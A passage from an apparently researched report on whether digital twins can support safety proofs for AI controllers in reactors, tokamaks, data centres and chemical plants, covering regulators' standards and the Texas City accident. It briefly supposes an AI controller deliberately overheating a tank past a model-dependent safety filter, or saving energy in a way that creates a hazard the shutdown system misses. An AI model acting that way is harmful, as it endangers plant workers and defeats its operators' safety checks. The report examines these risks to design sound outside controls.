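The second row is an example of the reduced-model gap. The two-variable model looked like a good substitute for the full one on the experiment used to derive it, but the controller based on it left a large, lasting error on a different experiment. Adding a term that responds to accumulated error largely fixed this.

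On the real device, the AI held the plasma steady in more than ten experiments. In seven that the researchers examined closely, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about as good as the conventional controller's, and it used the coil less. The conventional system controlled the plasma before and after a set period of AI control, which in one experiment lasted from 550 to 750 milliseconds.

Ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. They are also weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because feedback can make up for a lot of model error. If the plasma moves further than the model predicts, the controller measures the new position and corrects for it. A safety proof, however, has to establish beforehand that these corrections will always be large enough and arrive in time.

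Little restrained the AI while it was in control. In training it could apply up to 180 V in either direction, almost the coil's entire range in the simulation. The trial was probably acceptable because the tokamak could survive a failure. More than a third of its recent experiments had ended in a sudden loss of plasma, so one more would have been unwelcome but not unusual. A commercial fusion plant couldn't accept a failure rate close to that.

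### A research reactor at Purdue

Purdue University's PUR-1 is a small fission reactor for teaching and research. Its core of 16 fuel elements sits in a pool of water that cools it by natural circulation. In one five-hour experiment the pool warmed by about 1 °C. PUR-1 was the first reactor in the United States licensed for fully digital controls. These record more than 2,000 quantities, which makes the reactor well suited to a digital twin.

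Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a digital twin of a reactor in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*. A flow model calculates temperatures in the pool, another program follows individual neutrons through a detailed model of the core, and a third calculates how the reactor's power changes over time. The first two are far too slow to keep up with a reactor whose controls update every second. A neutron calculation originally took about two hours. The researchers cut this to 18 minutes, ran 2,500 calculations with the control rods in different positions, and trained a neural network to approximate the results.

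They tested these models separately:

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Detailed neutron model and measurements from more than 60 gold foils | 6.75% |
| Neural network and detailed neutron model, across the whole core | 3.62% |
| Neural network and the gold foils | 17.81% |
| Flow model and measured pool temperature | 1.37% |
| Power model and recorded data | 6.89% |

The first two differences add up to about 10 per cent, but the neural network differed from the foil measurements by almost 18 per cent. This is probably because the foils were at the edge of the core, and the network was least accurate near the edges and the control rods. In some spots it differed from the detailed model by up to 70 per cent. Averages like these can't be added to bound the error between a fast model and the plant. A proof would need an error bound for each location it depends on.

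The researchers then ran the complete twin while operators twice raised the reactor from zero to 10 per cent of full power, then to 65 per cent, and shut it down. The twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average, just within the design target of more than 90 per cent accuracy. Theos and colleagues attribute most of the error to the curves that relate each control rod's position to its effect, and to errors passed from one model to the next. In an earlier test on a narrower task, an algorithm tested with the twin predicted changes in one indicator of steady power with 99 per cent accuracy, according to Purdue University.

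The twin also checks for anomalies with a Kalman filter and a test on the residual. If noise alone exceeds the test's threshold one time in twenty and the test runs every second, it would give about 180 false alarms an hour. The researchers can raise the threshold and look at how often alarms occur over a longer period, but this slows the response.

The wiring limits what the twin can do to the reactor. Data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, so the twin cannot send commands to the three control rods. The researchers installed a separate rod in the pool, with its own motor and sensors, which the twin can command. Moving this rod has a slight effect on how many neutrons the core produces.

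The auxiliary rod allows a safety argument that hardly depends on the twin. Most neutrons from fission appear at once, but in PUR-1 about 0.75 per cent appear after a delay, and these keep changes in power slow enough to control. If $k$ is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, the requirement is

$$k - 1 < 0.0075$$

If the reactor is steady, with $k = 1$, and moving the auxiliary rod through its whole range would raise $k$ by less than 0.0075, then no command to that rod can break the requirement by itself, however badly the AI behaves or the twin predicts. Theos and colleagues describe the rod's effect as small. They measured it by moving the rod in small steps while an operator compensated with the reactor's own controls. The argument still depends on that measurement being right, but the measurement is much easier to check than the whole twin.

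### Was an AI in control of PUR-1?

*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reported that engineers had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically for the first time in the United States. *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, July 2026), which appears to concern the same work, describes two stages, only the second of which used AI. In the first stage, an ordinary digital control loop adjusted the power. In the second, a reinforcement-learning model adjusted it while running inside software that simulates the reactor's physics.

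The system linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia. The AI moved the auxiliary rod to smooth out small power fluctuations, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety system could overrule the AI throughout. The announcement gives no figures for how steady the AI kept the power or how long it was in control, so the experiment mainly shows that the arrangement can work.

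The Purdue group has designed a more independent controller, described in slides by Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the work. AI models first identify what the reactor is doing and look for faulty or manipulated signals. Fixed rules limit which actions the controller may consider, and a neural network forecasts the result of each. The controller discards any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit and picks the best of the rest.

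A rule against moving a rod by more than a centimetre holds even if the forecast is wrong. The forecast can catch a danger that the rules allow, but only if the network predicts it. Theos and colleagues warn that validating models offline is not enough, because they become unreliable when the reactor moves outside the conditions in their training data. A safety check is most likely to be needed in those conditions.

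### Data centres without a twin

DeepMind modelled Google's data centre cooling with neural networks rather than a physical simulator of the building. The chillers, pumps and cooling towers affect each other in complicated ways, but they are heavily instrumented, and Google had years of records. DeepMind trained the networks on these records to predict how different settings would affect energy use. In 2016 it reported that following the AI's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent.

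Two years later DeepMind described a version that acted directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of many possible actions and chose one that would save energy within limits set by the operators. It discarded actions whose results it couldn't predict with confidence. The local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time, and the system would return to its conventional rules if the AI failed. Energy savings averaged about 30 per cent, having grown over several months as the AI gathered more data.

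DeepMind and Google later tried a related system in two commercial buildings. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent.

Like other purely learned models, these networks belong at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models. That was tolerable here because warm air in a data centre usually takes minutes to become a problem, the operators' limits kept the equipment near familiar conditions, and a mistake was most likely to waste energy or slow computers down. Learning from the real building also avoids the gap between simulator and plant in normal running, but the AI can learn about dangerous conditions this way only if somebody lets them happen.

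### Designs with little operating record

*Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a more ambitious use of a twin, in a design for laboratories where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. A language model can write a procedure that is correct as code but mixes two chemicals that react violently, so the design puts several checks between the AI and the equipment.

The AI submits a request. The system reserves the equipment, records its present state and simulates the procedure in a digital twin. It checks the simulated result against limits on temperature, pressure and chemical compatibility before letting the robots start, then monitors them until they finish. If a step fails, the system stops and tries to return to the earlier state. The idea comes from databases, which can undo an incomplete transaction. A laboratory often can't undo a step, such as mixing two chemicals, so the check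 before execution matters more than in a database.

While the equipment runs, a filter adjusts each command from the AI as little as safety allows. It solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_{AI}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

Here $u_{AI}$ is the command the AI outputs, $u$ is the command the equipment receives, and $h$ is the distance to the safety limit. For the cooled reactor, $h$ could be $110 - T$. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 per minute, the filter lets the tank warm by at most 1 °C a minute at 100 °C and 0.1 °C a minute at 109 °C. The warming slows as the temperature approaches the limit, and the temperature never crosses it.

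This is a real guarantee, and it covers any AI, including one that is trying to overheat the tank. But the filter has to work out how fast the tank will warm, and for that it uses the model. Suppose that the model underestimates the warming by 0.5 °C a minute and that the AI keeps asking for as much heat as it can get. The real tank then warms at

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.1\,(110 - T) + 0.5$$

and settles at 115 °C. The filter sees the true temperature throughout and still lets the tank pass the limit. If engineers know that the error can't exceed 0.5 °C a minute, they can set the filter's limit at 105 °C and the guarantee holds again.

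ARIA's programme includes a project on biopharmaceutical manufacturing, in which living cells in a tank produce a drug. The project also has little operating record, but unlike the deployments above, it is meant to produce a certificate that covers the controller and a world model together. The plant is closed and well instrumented, but the cells are likely to be hard to model because they change as they grow and divide. A heat balance can describe the tank, but no equally simple law predicts what the cells will produce, so the model would probably need wide error bounds.

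### What each controller depended on

The controllers that have run in real facilities used models in different ways, and their protection differed too.

| Controller | Use of a model | What the AI could change | Protection outside the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Simulator for training | Two valves, within fixed rules | Alarms, interlocks and operators |
| DIII-D heating | Simulator for training | Heating power, within fixed limits | Checks on measurements, conflicts and commands |
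| EXL-50U | Simulator for training and comparison | Voltage of one set of coils | Conventional control outside a set period |
| PUR-1 | Twin for prediction, simulator software for running the AI | One auxiliary rod | The reactor's separate safety system |
| Google's data centres | Neural networks trained on plant records | Cooling settings, within operators' limits | A second check by local controls, and operators |

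Human supervision was the most important safeguard at ENEOS and Google, where the process is slow enough for an operator to step in. Operators could not step in during the 200 milliseconds when the AI controlled the tokamak plasma, so the researchers relied on choosing when the AI would act. At PUR-1, the strongest protection was probably the physical separation between the twin and the reactor's rods, because it doesn't depend on software working correctly.

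These projects used simulation mostly to improve performance. A better simulator produced a controller that saved more steam or held a plasma more steadily, and a poor one would have wasted time. The projects could use models with errors of 9 per cent, or with correction factors above 2, because a bad prediction was unlikely to cause an accident. Their success shows that twins can be good enough for training controllers. We can learn much less from it about whether a twin can support a safety proof, because none of the projects relied on one for that.

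The outside protections also rest on assumptions about the plant. At Taum Sauk, for example, the backup system's probes were too high to stop the overflow. If an interlock has never operated, years of trouble-free running don't show whether it is unnecessary or set wrongly.

A first useful proof in a plant like ENEOS's might therefore concern the limits around the AI. Engineers could try to show that no sequence of valve movements within the fixed rules can make the column dangerous before an interlock acts. As in the Simplex architecture, they wouldn't have to analyse the AI, but they would still need a model of the column that allows for every permitted movement, including many that neither the operators nor the AI have ever made.

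## What do regulators and standards bodies accept a twin as evidence for?

For more than 30 years, US regulators have relied on detailed models of particular nuclear plants to train and examine operators, but not to approve controllers. Safety standards for chemical plants allow a controller that nobody has proved safe, as long as a separate system can shut the plant down. Newer guidance on twins and AI offers methods and principles but few numerical requirements.

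### Simulators for nuclear operators

Operators at US nuclear plants train in replica control rooms, where a computer model of the plant drives the displays and alarms. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave plant owners until May 1991 to provide simulators for operators' examinations. Live sensor data don't update these simulators, so they are not twins in the sense used here. But each normally represents one plant, called the reference plant, and the owner has to keep the simulator consistent with it.

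The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities*, requires a simulator to show the expected plant response to operators' actions and to normal, transient and accident conditions, but only those "to which the simulator has been designed to respond". If trainees use it to gain experience required for a licence, its model of the core must match the plant's most recent load of fuel. Owners must test the simulator throughout its life, correct the discrepancies they find, and let the NRC see any test failures they haven't yet corrected.

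The rule sets no numerical tolerances. Those come from an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, whose current version is the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2024). An early draft that Elliott (1980) circulated in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* allowed an error of 2 per cent in critical quantities such as reactor power and 10 per cent in others. It also limited drift in the simulator's values at steady full power to 2 per cent in an hour. NRC's *Follow Up Questions & Answers*, which records staff answers from 2003 and 2004, confirms that the 1998 edition kept a 2 per cent tolerance for certain steady readings.

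*Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities*, a 2012 NRC inspection procedure, describes the main tests. The table combines it with the staff answers and a later draft guide.

| Test | What the owner does | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running | Holds the simulator at constant power | Certain readings are within 2 per cent of the plant's |
| Normal operation | Goes from cold shutdown to full power and back | The plant's own procedures work on the simulator |
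| Malfunctions and transients | Simulates events such as a reactor trip or a loss of coolant flow through the core | Readings move in the expected direction, and alarms and automatic actions match the plant's |
| Core performance | Repeats measurements made on the real core, such as the effect of a control rod | The results meet the limits in the plant's procedures |
| After a real event | Replays the event | The sequence has no significant deviation from the real one |

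Elliott's draft required simulated readings to change in the right direction and by the right amount during a transient. The later criteria mention only the direction. Requiring alarms to match limits the error somewhat, because the simulated reading has to cross an alarm threshold whenever the real one would.

A twin of the cooled reactor could pass such tests and still be a poor basis for a proof. The two versions that agree at 80 °C but differ by 56 per cent in reaction rate at 110 °C could both meet a 2 per cent tolerance in steady running. If the cooling failed, both would correctly predict that the tank heats up and would set off an alarm at 90 °C, so the tests wouldn't show which was right.

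For many accidents, there is no plant record to compare with. NRC staff then accept a best estimate from engineering analysis, or ask experts to confirm that the main readings moved in the expected direction. A severe-accident test may therefore compare one model with another. According to the staff answers, if a new model disagrees with an old one that had passed its tests, and the estimates behind those tests are in doubt, the owner has to work out new estimates and may have to retrain operators who learned from the wrong model.

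Replaying a real event is the best of these tests, because the result can be compared with what the plant actually did. NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), a draft guide that isn't official policy, encourages but doesn't require owners to do this within 120 days. Grid planners must now carry out similar validation after disturbances. However, well-run plants have few such events to replay.

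### Why this is less than a safety proof

The NRC's main worry about simulators is what it calls negative training, in which an operator learns something that would be wrong in the real plant. Its staff treat a simulator error as minor if it doesn't affect what operators do. That is reasonable for training, since people don't react to a pressure reading that is half a per cent too low, but an error that small could matter to a proof or to an AI controller trained on the simulator.

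The standard's scope also reflects its use in training. The American Nuclear Society (2019) dropped a fixed list of malfunctions from the latest edition, partly because some did not apply to new reactor designs. Owners now choose which malfunctions to simulate by analysing what their operators need to learn. The society considered covering long scenarios, emergency drills and accidents like the one at Fukushima, but decided they were outside the standard's scope. A safety proof would have to cover any malfunction that could cause harm, whether or not operators needed to practise it.

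Updates can be slow too. Under the 1998 edition, owners had up to 18 months to first update the simulator's design data, and then had to review new data once a year. In a clarification of the 2009 edition, the American Nuclear Society explained that updating the design data is separate from changing the simulator to match the plant. NRC staff do expect a simulator used in examinations to match the plant as built in almost all circumstances. If it doesn't, the owner can seek approval to use it anyway and teach operators about the difference, but neither step would fix a proof based on an outdated model.

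The owner, not the NRC, certifies that the models are right, and NRC inspectors check a sample of the tests. Under the 2012 procedure, inspectors have about 40 hours on site and check at least one steady-state test, two transients and five malfunctions. The current procedure (NRC, 2024) includes a checklist on which any "no" counts as a performance deficiency and typically leads to a violation. According to the draft guide, the NRC's quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants do not apply to training simulators.

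Still, an operator of an AI-run plant could borrow much from this system. Owners are legally required to look for discrepancies, record and correct them, and show inspectors any that remain. The owner of a twin that supported a safety proof would need the same duty, with tighter tolerances and a rule that the proof lapses while a relevant discrepancy is unresolved.

### What nuclear regulators say about twins and AI

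The NRC has studied digital twins since at least 2021 but has not set a standard for them. NRC's *Digital Twins* lists four reports from 2021 and 2022 and says that staff are still assessing possible regulatory frameworks and guidance. One of them, *Regulatory Considerations for Nuclear Energy Applications of Digital Twin Technologies* (2022), states that it contains no binding requirements and does not change the agency's position. More recently, Torres Davis (2025), in *Advancing IST with Digital Twins and Condition Monitoring*, describes NRC staff evaluating twins for monitoring the condition of equipment and testing it while a plant is in service, though a disclaimer says the slides may not represent an agreed staff position.

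The US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published high-level principles on AI in September 2024. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the principles did not set out specific regulatory steps, and that the NRC was still working out how an applicant would have to prove that an AI system is safe and secure enough.

None of these documents specifies how accurate a twin must be before it may influence a reactor's controls. A developer would instead have to satisfy the rules that apply to any control equipment. The NRC's general design criteria, which date from 1971, call for the control and protection systems to be separate enough that the protection system still works if the control system fails. The experiment Patel reported at Purdue's PUR-1 reactor was consistent with this principle, since the reactor's own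 safety system could overrule the automatic control.

### How a plant can use an unproved controller

The process industries have turned this separation into a quantitative method. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, a version for chemical plants, refineries and similar facilities. Engineers list the ways the plant could cause harm, set a tolerable frequency for each, and choose layers of protection that together keep each below its limit.

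One of these layers is often a safety instrumented system. Each of its functions has a safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function the plant needs at most once a year, SIL 1 means it fails between one time in 100 and one in 10 when called on. Each higher level makes the permitted failure probability ten times smaller, up to SIL 4.

Suppose the reactor also has a relief valve that vents the tank if the shutdown fails. The expected frequency of a burst is

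$$f = d \times p_{trip} \times p_{relief}$$

where $d$ is how often the controller lets the tank reach the shutdown temperature, and the other two terms are the probabilities that the shutdown and the relief valve fail. If $d$ is once in ten years, $p_{trip}$ is one in 1,000 and $p_{relief}$ is one in 100, the tank should burst about once in a million years. The calculation doesn't require anyone to understand the controller. It needs only an upper limit on how often the controller gets into trouble.

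IEC 61511 sets deliberately conservative limits on the reliability that engineers may claim for an ordinary control system. If the system wasn't built to the standard, they may not assume that its dangerous failures are rarer than one every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if it has a long trouble-free record. They also may not credit it with reducing any risk by more than a factor of ten.

The AI's behaviour still matters, because a burst would be ten times as likely as in the example if the AI drove the tank to the shutdown temperature once a year. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If 1 per cent of the controller's failures came from a thermometer that the shutdown system also uses, the shutdown would fail in about 1.1 per cent of cases instead of 0.1 per cent, and bursts would be 11 times as frequent. Engineers therefore normally give the shutdown system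 its own sensors, logic and valves, and an AI controller should have no way to change the shutdown system's settings.

An independent shutdown system doesn't protect against a hazard that engineers left off their list, and they usually draw up that list with a conventional controller in mind. An AI controller might learn to save energy by running the tank cooler, which lets unreacted feed build up. A shutdown triggered by high temperature wouldn't activate while the tank was cool. When the reaction finally accelerated, closing the feed valve would be too late, because the feed would already be in the tank.

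Engineers could run the AI in a twin to search for dangerous states that the shutdown system was not designed to catch, then add a trip, such as one that closes the feed valve when the tank is too cold. A correct finding is valuable even if the twin is inaccurate elsewhere, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the plant is safe.

### AI inside the safety system

The standards are much stricter about AI in the shutdown system itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a possible technique for correcting faults in safety software, but marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

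In 2024, the IEC and ISO published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It distinguishes between AI that is part of a safety function, AI used only to develop one, and AI outside the function that can affect it indirectly. An AI controller for the reactor would fall in the last group, because it can make the plant need its shutdown system more often. The report also sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can assess them with existing safety standards, with additional methods, or not at all.

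ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to go further. Neither TR 5469 nor the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers a routine way for a large neural network to achieve a safety integrity level (SIL). Under these standards, operators can therefore use an AI controller fairly easily if the plant's safety case doesn't rely on it, but would find it hard to put the AI in the shutdown layer.

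### An assurance case for an airspace twin

None of these regimes directly addresses whether a twin is accurate enough for an AI system that depends on it. A British project has tried to answer this question for air traffic control. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that London's area control centre manages, mostly between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. The air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built the twin to train and test AI controllers. It uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

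Keane and colleagues use an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Safety engineers have used such cases for decades. Here the main claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy means how closely the twin's values match real data. Fidelity means how realistic the twin is, for example whether it includes all the relevant parts in enough detail and obeys physical laws.

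The argument has four strands, and each depends on the one before:

1. The data fed into the twin match the real world.
2. The twin can replay past flights accurately from those data.
3. Its predictions of where aircraft will go match the replay.
4. The AI agents that rely on it can perform accurately and realistically.

Separating the first three lets engineers find where an error comes from. If a predicted flight path is wrong, they can check whether the replay had the aircraft in the wrong place to begin with.

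Each strand has its own measures. One problem with the data is that the records may show "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Checking the original radio messages would take too long, so the researchers use radar data to measure how long pilots waited and relabel the instruction accordingly.

For the replay, they compare each aircraft's starting position, airspeed and route with the data, and check that the twin carries out controllers' instructions correctly. The twin cannot yet represent holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. It also updates only every six seconds, so rounding the time of a turn instruction could noticeably shift the predicted path. An airliner at 450 knots covers about 1.4 km in six seconds, and controllers normally keep aircraft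 at the same height at least 9.3 km apart.

The predictions come from a model that combines physics with machine learning and produces a range of possible paths. A natural test is how often that range contains the real path. This is close to the coverage tests used for conformance, though the paper doesn't require the twin to allow everything aircraft can do.

The case also defines an operating envelope, which excludes emergency, military and police flights. During live use, the twin would warn the AI when conditions left this envelope, and the AI might then hand control back to a person. The exclusion is sensible for training data, but a safety argument would need to address separately how people or other systems would take over in time in an emergency.

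The layered structure would suit a chemical reactor, with strands that might cover the sensors, the estimate of the tank's present state, the forecast and the controller. To support a proof, engineers would have to bound the error in each. If the first three errors each stayed within their bounds 99 per cent of the time, all three would do so together at least 97 per cent of the time, even if the errors were related. That is far below what a safety specification usually requires.

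Keane and colleagues' assurance case is unfinished, and they do not yet claim that the twin has met its goal. The case is meant to show what evidence they need and what thresholds that evidence must reach. They leave out safety, security and explainability because the twin is currently for training and testing AI agents, not for directing real aircraft. They note that safety would be critical in operational use, and that a safety argument would still depend on the twin being accurate enough. Assuring the twin therefore comes before assuring an AI controller and the twin together.

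### Guidance for industrial twins and agents

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has a recommended practice for assuring twins, DNV-RP-A204. It ranks twins by what they can do, from standalone models, through twins that describe, diagnose and predict, to those that recommend actions or act autonomously. Under the practice, the confidence a user needs in a twin depends on the decision it supports and the consequences of an error. This is sensible because an error that would only delay maintenance could be dangerous if the twin were setting a valve. The practice also calls for assurance to continue while the twin is in use, but it is voluntary, and DNV sells assurance services.

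Government guidance deals more with the AI than with the model of the plant. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several other national agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, monitor AI models for drift, and have a way to run the plant if the AI fails. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions, but they set no accuracy threshold for a twin.

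The most ambitious proposal from an industry body is van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, published in February 2026, which sets out ten "laws" for industrial AI agents. An agent would only propose actions, and a separate layer would check each one against fixed limits before it reached the equipment. The system would record enough to reconstruct every decision. People could override the agent at any time, and if the agent failed, it would hand over to a simpler controller instead of just stopping.

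The consortium's members include companies that sell twins, and van Schalkwyk works for XMPro, a supplier of industrial software. The document carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. It says twins already provide such checks in production but gives no failure rates or test results.

Much of the proposal is good engineering, and it resembles the Simplex architecture and the checks at DIII-D. But it gives the twin a more important role than the functional-safety standards give any model in normal operation. In its process-plant example, an agent queries the twin about thermodynamic limits and the safety system's state before recommending a change to a reactor. If the twin's value for the jacket's cooling is outdated, the agent may recommend a change that the real jacket can't handle.

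The ten laws require proof that an agent cannot break critical rules, but they don't specify how accurate the twin must be or how to measure its accuracy. A plant that follows IEC 61511 could still use such a twin as an extra check. Unless engineers built the check to the standard, they could credit it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Even that credit would require that the check not fail for the same reasons as the controller, which it might if the AI had trained in the same twin.

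## Does closing and instrumenting a facility remove the unknowns?

A digital twin has much less to represent in a closed facility than in a grid, and the facility's owner can rebuild the parts that are hard to model. But people, materials and power still come in from outside, and several instruments can be wrong at once. An AI controller may also steer the facility towards conditions in which the twin is inaccurate.

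### The case for closing a facility

People designed every part of an industrial plant. Its engineers have drawings of the pipes and the manufacturer's test curve for each pump, and they can test a doubtful valve on a bench. The inputs are limited because a feed pipe can carry only so much. The few people who go in have training and written procedures. Where the twin is uncertain, the owner can add another flow meter or 20 more thermometers and engineers can repeat a test as often as the budget allows, neither of which is possible for a city's traffic.

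Ammann argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that proofs of this kind are best suited to domains with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grid control. A chemical plant in normal operation fits that description at least as well.

The owner can also change the plant to suit the model. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out in a comment on Ammann's essay that semiconductor engineers follow design rules that keep their chips' behaviour predictable. A plant's engineers could install interlocks that block dangerous combinations of valve positions. They could also store less hazardous material, or slow the process down so that a fallback controller has an hour to act instead of a minute.

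The cooled reactor shows how much a redesign can achieve. Suppose the engineers dilute the feed until the reaction of all of it would heat the liquid by 80 °C, and the feed never arrives warmer than 25 °C. If $C_{in}$ is the concentration of the incoming feed, let

$$z = T + 80\,\frac{C}{C_{in}}$$

This is the temperature the tank would reach if all its unreacted feed reacted at once without any cooling. When some feed reacts, $T$ rises and the second term falls by the same amount, so $z$ stays the same. Fresh feed pulls $z$ towards a value no higher than 105, and a jacket colder than the tank can only lower $z$. A tank that starts with $z$ below 105 therefore never gets hotter than 105 °C, even if the cooling fails completely.

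The argument doesn't depend on $k_0$, $E$ or $UA$, so it still holds if scale builds up on the jacket or the reaction speeds up more than expected at 110 °C. The drawback is that the same output requires a larger tank.

### What a closed system means

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true of the world. The paper discusses models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste, which governments were using to justify decisions about public safety. It argues that verification is possible only in a closed system, where every component has been established independently and is known to be correct.

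Fencing a facility doesn't make it a closed system in this sense. For example, "if the cooling valve opens, the tank cools" is false when somebody shuts off the water main, and any list of such exceptions may be incomplete. Oreskes and colleagues consider only purely formal structures, such as mathematical proofs, to be fully closed.

They give several reasons why models of the earth are open, some of which apply less to a plant. Hydrologists never know how easily water flows through all the rock between their boreholes, whereas engineers can test every pump. But both kinds of model average over details. The water speed in a groundwater model is not the speed in any actual pore, and the reactor's twin has one temperature for the whole tank. Geologists measure small samples and apply the results to blocks of rock many metres across, and chemical engineers heat a few grams in a calorimeter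 and apply the result to a tank holding tonnes. Finally, every measurement relies on assumptions about the instrument, in a factory as in a borehole.

If such a model disagrees with the data, the modellers may be unable to tell which assumption is at fault, and even a model that agrees may contain two errors that cancel each other out. Oreskes and colleagues use the term "forced empirical adequacy" for models that need more adjustment whenever more data arrive. The term fairly describes a twin whose engineers recalibrate it every week.

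Their argument is too general to settle the question by itself. They conclude that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, which would also apply to the calculations behind a bridge. They accept that a model is less likely to be flawed if it passes more tests, and more varied ones, and a closed plant makes such tests easier. Redesign can also reduce the number of assumptions that have to be true. The 105 °C limit depends on only a few facts, mainly the feed's strength and temperature, its heat capacity, the heat of the reaction and the absence of any other reaction. Engineers can check most of these separately, which is close to the independent knowledge that Oreskes and colleagues ask for.

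### What still crosses the boundary

Some of those facts depend on the outside world. If a supplier delivers feed that is 10 per cent too concentrated, the upper bound on the tank's temperature rises from 105 to $25 + 88 = 113$ °C, which is above the safety limit of 110. A contaminant might start a second reaction whose heat isn't included in $z$. Hot weather warms the cooling water. A power cut can stop the stirrer, so that the temperature is no longer the same throughout the tank.

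People also go in and out, most of all during maintenance. In early 2005, BP shut down part of a unit at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) on the explosion that followed, three contractor crews were still working in the unit when BP decided to restart a distillation tower there. Maintenance on neighbouring units had brought in more contractors, whose office trailers stood as close as 121 feet to the drum that later overflowed. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. On the morning of the restart, an experienced supervisor left for a family emergency, and nobody qualified took over.

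Start-ups are dangerous in general. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found in 15 years of records that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal running. A twin fitted to steady operation has the least data on start-ups.

Decisions made far from the plant also affect its safety. BP aimed to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005, and its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. A twin built from heat and mass balances would not have shown these cuts. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that US rules require a safety review of such changes, as they do for changes to equipment. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) lists that recommendation as still open.

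Attackers can also cross the boundary. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists deliberate manipulation of data and observations among the ways a world model can come to support an unsafe decision.

### The level gauge at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, the operators pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The start-up procedure required them to send liquid from the tower to storage, but an operator had closed the valve.

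The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. It measured the liquid's buoyant force on a submerged body called a displacer. While the liquid's surface was between the top and bottom of the displacer, a rising level increased that force. Once the liquid covered the displacer completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density.

The CSB found in tests that a submerged displacer would read 100 per cent in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. Heating the liquid at the base of the tower to about 300 °F (149 °C) lowered its relative density to about 0.55, so the reading was $0.55/0.705$, or 78 per cent. The displayed level therefore fell as a furnace heated the liquid, even though the real level was rising.

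| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At 1:14 p.m. liquid ran out of the top of the tower and into a pipe, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves led to a drum with a chimney open to the air. Liquid shot out of the chimney and formed a vapour cloud, which the engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

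The transmitter still worked when investigators tested it, but its calibration was wrong. The data sheet that technicians were supposed to use to calibrate it had not been updated since 1975, when the tower held a different liquid in another process. In a twin's equations, this is an error in $h$, the function that relates the plant's state to its sensor readings. Even with perfect equations for the tower itself, a twin could have estimated its state incorrectly.

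A twin with a mass balance might have prevented the accident, because three hours of inflow with no outflow can't produce a falling level. The control-room display did not make that imbalance clear. But if the twin had used a Kalman filter that gave more weight to the level transmitter than to the flow meters, its estimate of the level would have kept falling. A proof that assumed the true level was within a foot of the reading would have been wrong by about 150 feet.

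Someone who favours closed facilities can correctly reply that Texas City was badly instrumented. Pressure gauges at the top and bottom of the tower would have detected the weight of the liquid, since 48 metres of it at that density adds about 260 kilopascals, more than twice atmospheric pressure. The gauges would have helped because their readings depend on a different assumption from the displacer's.

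### When several instruments fail together

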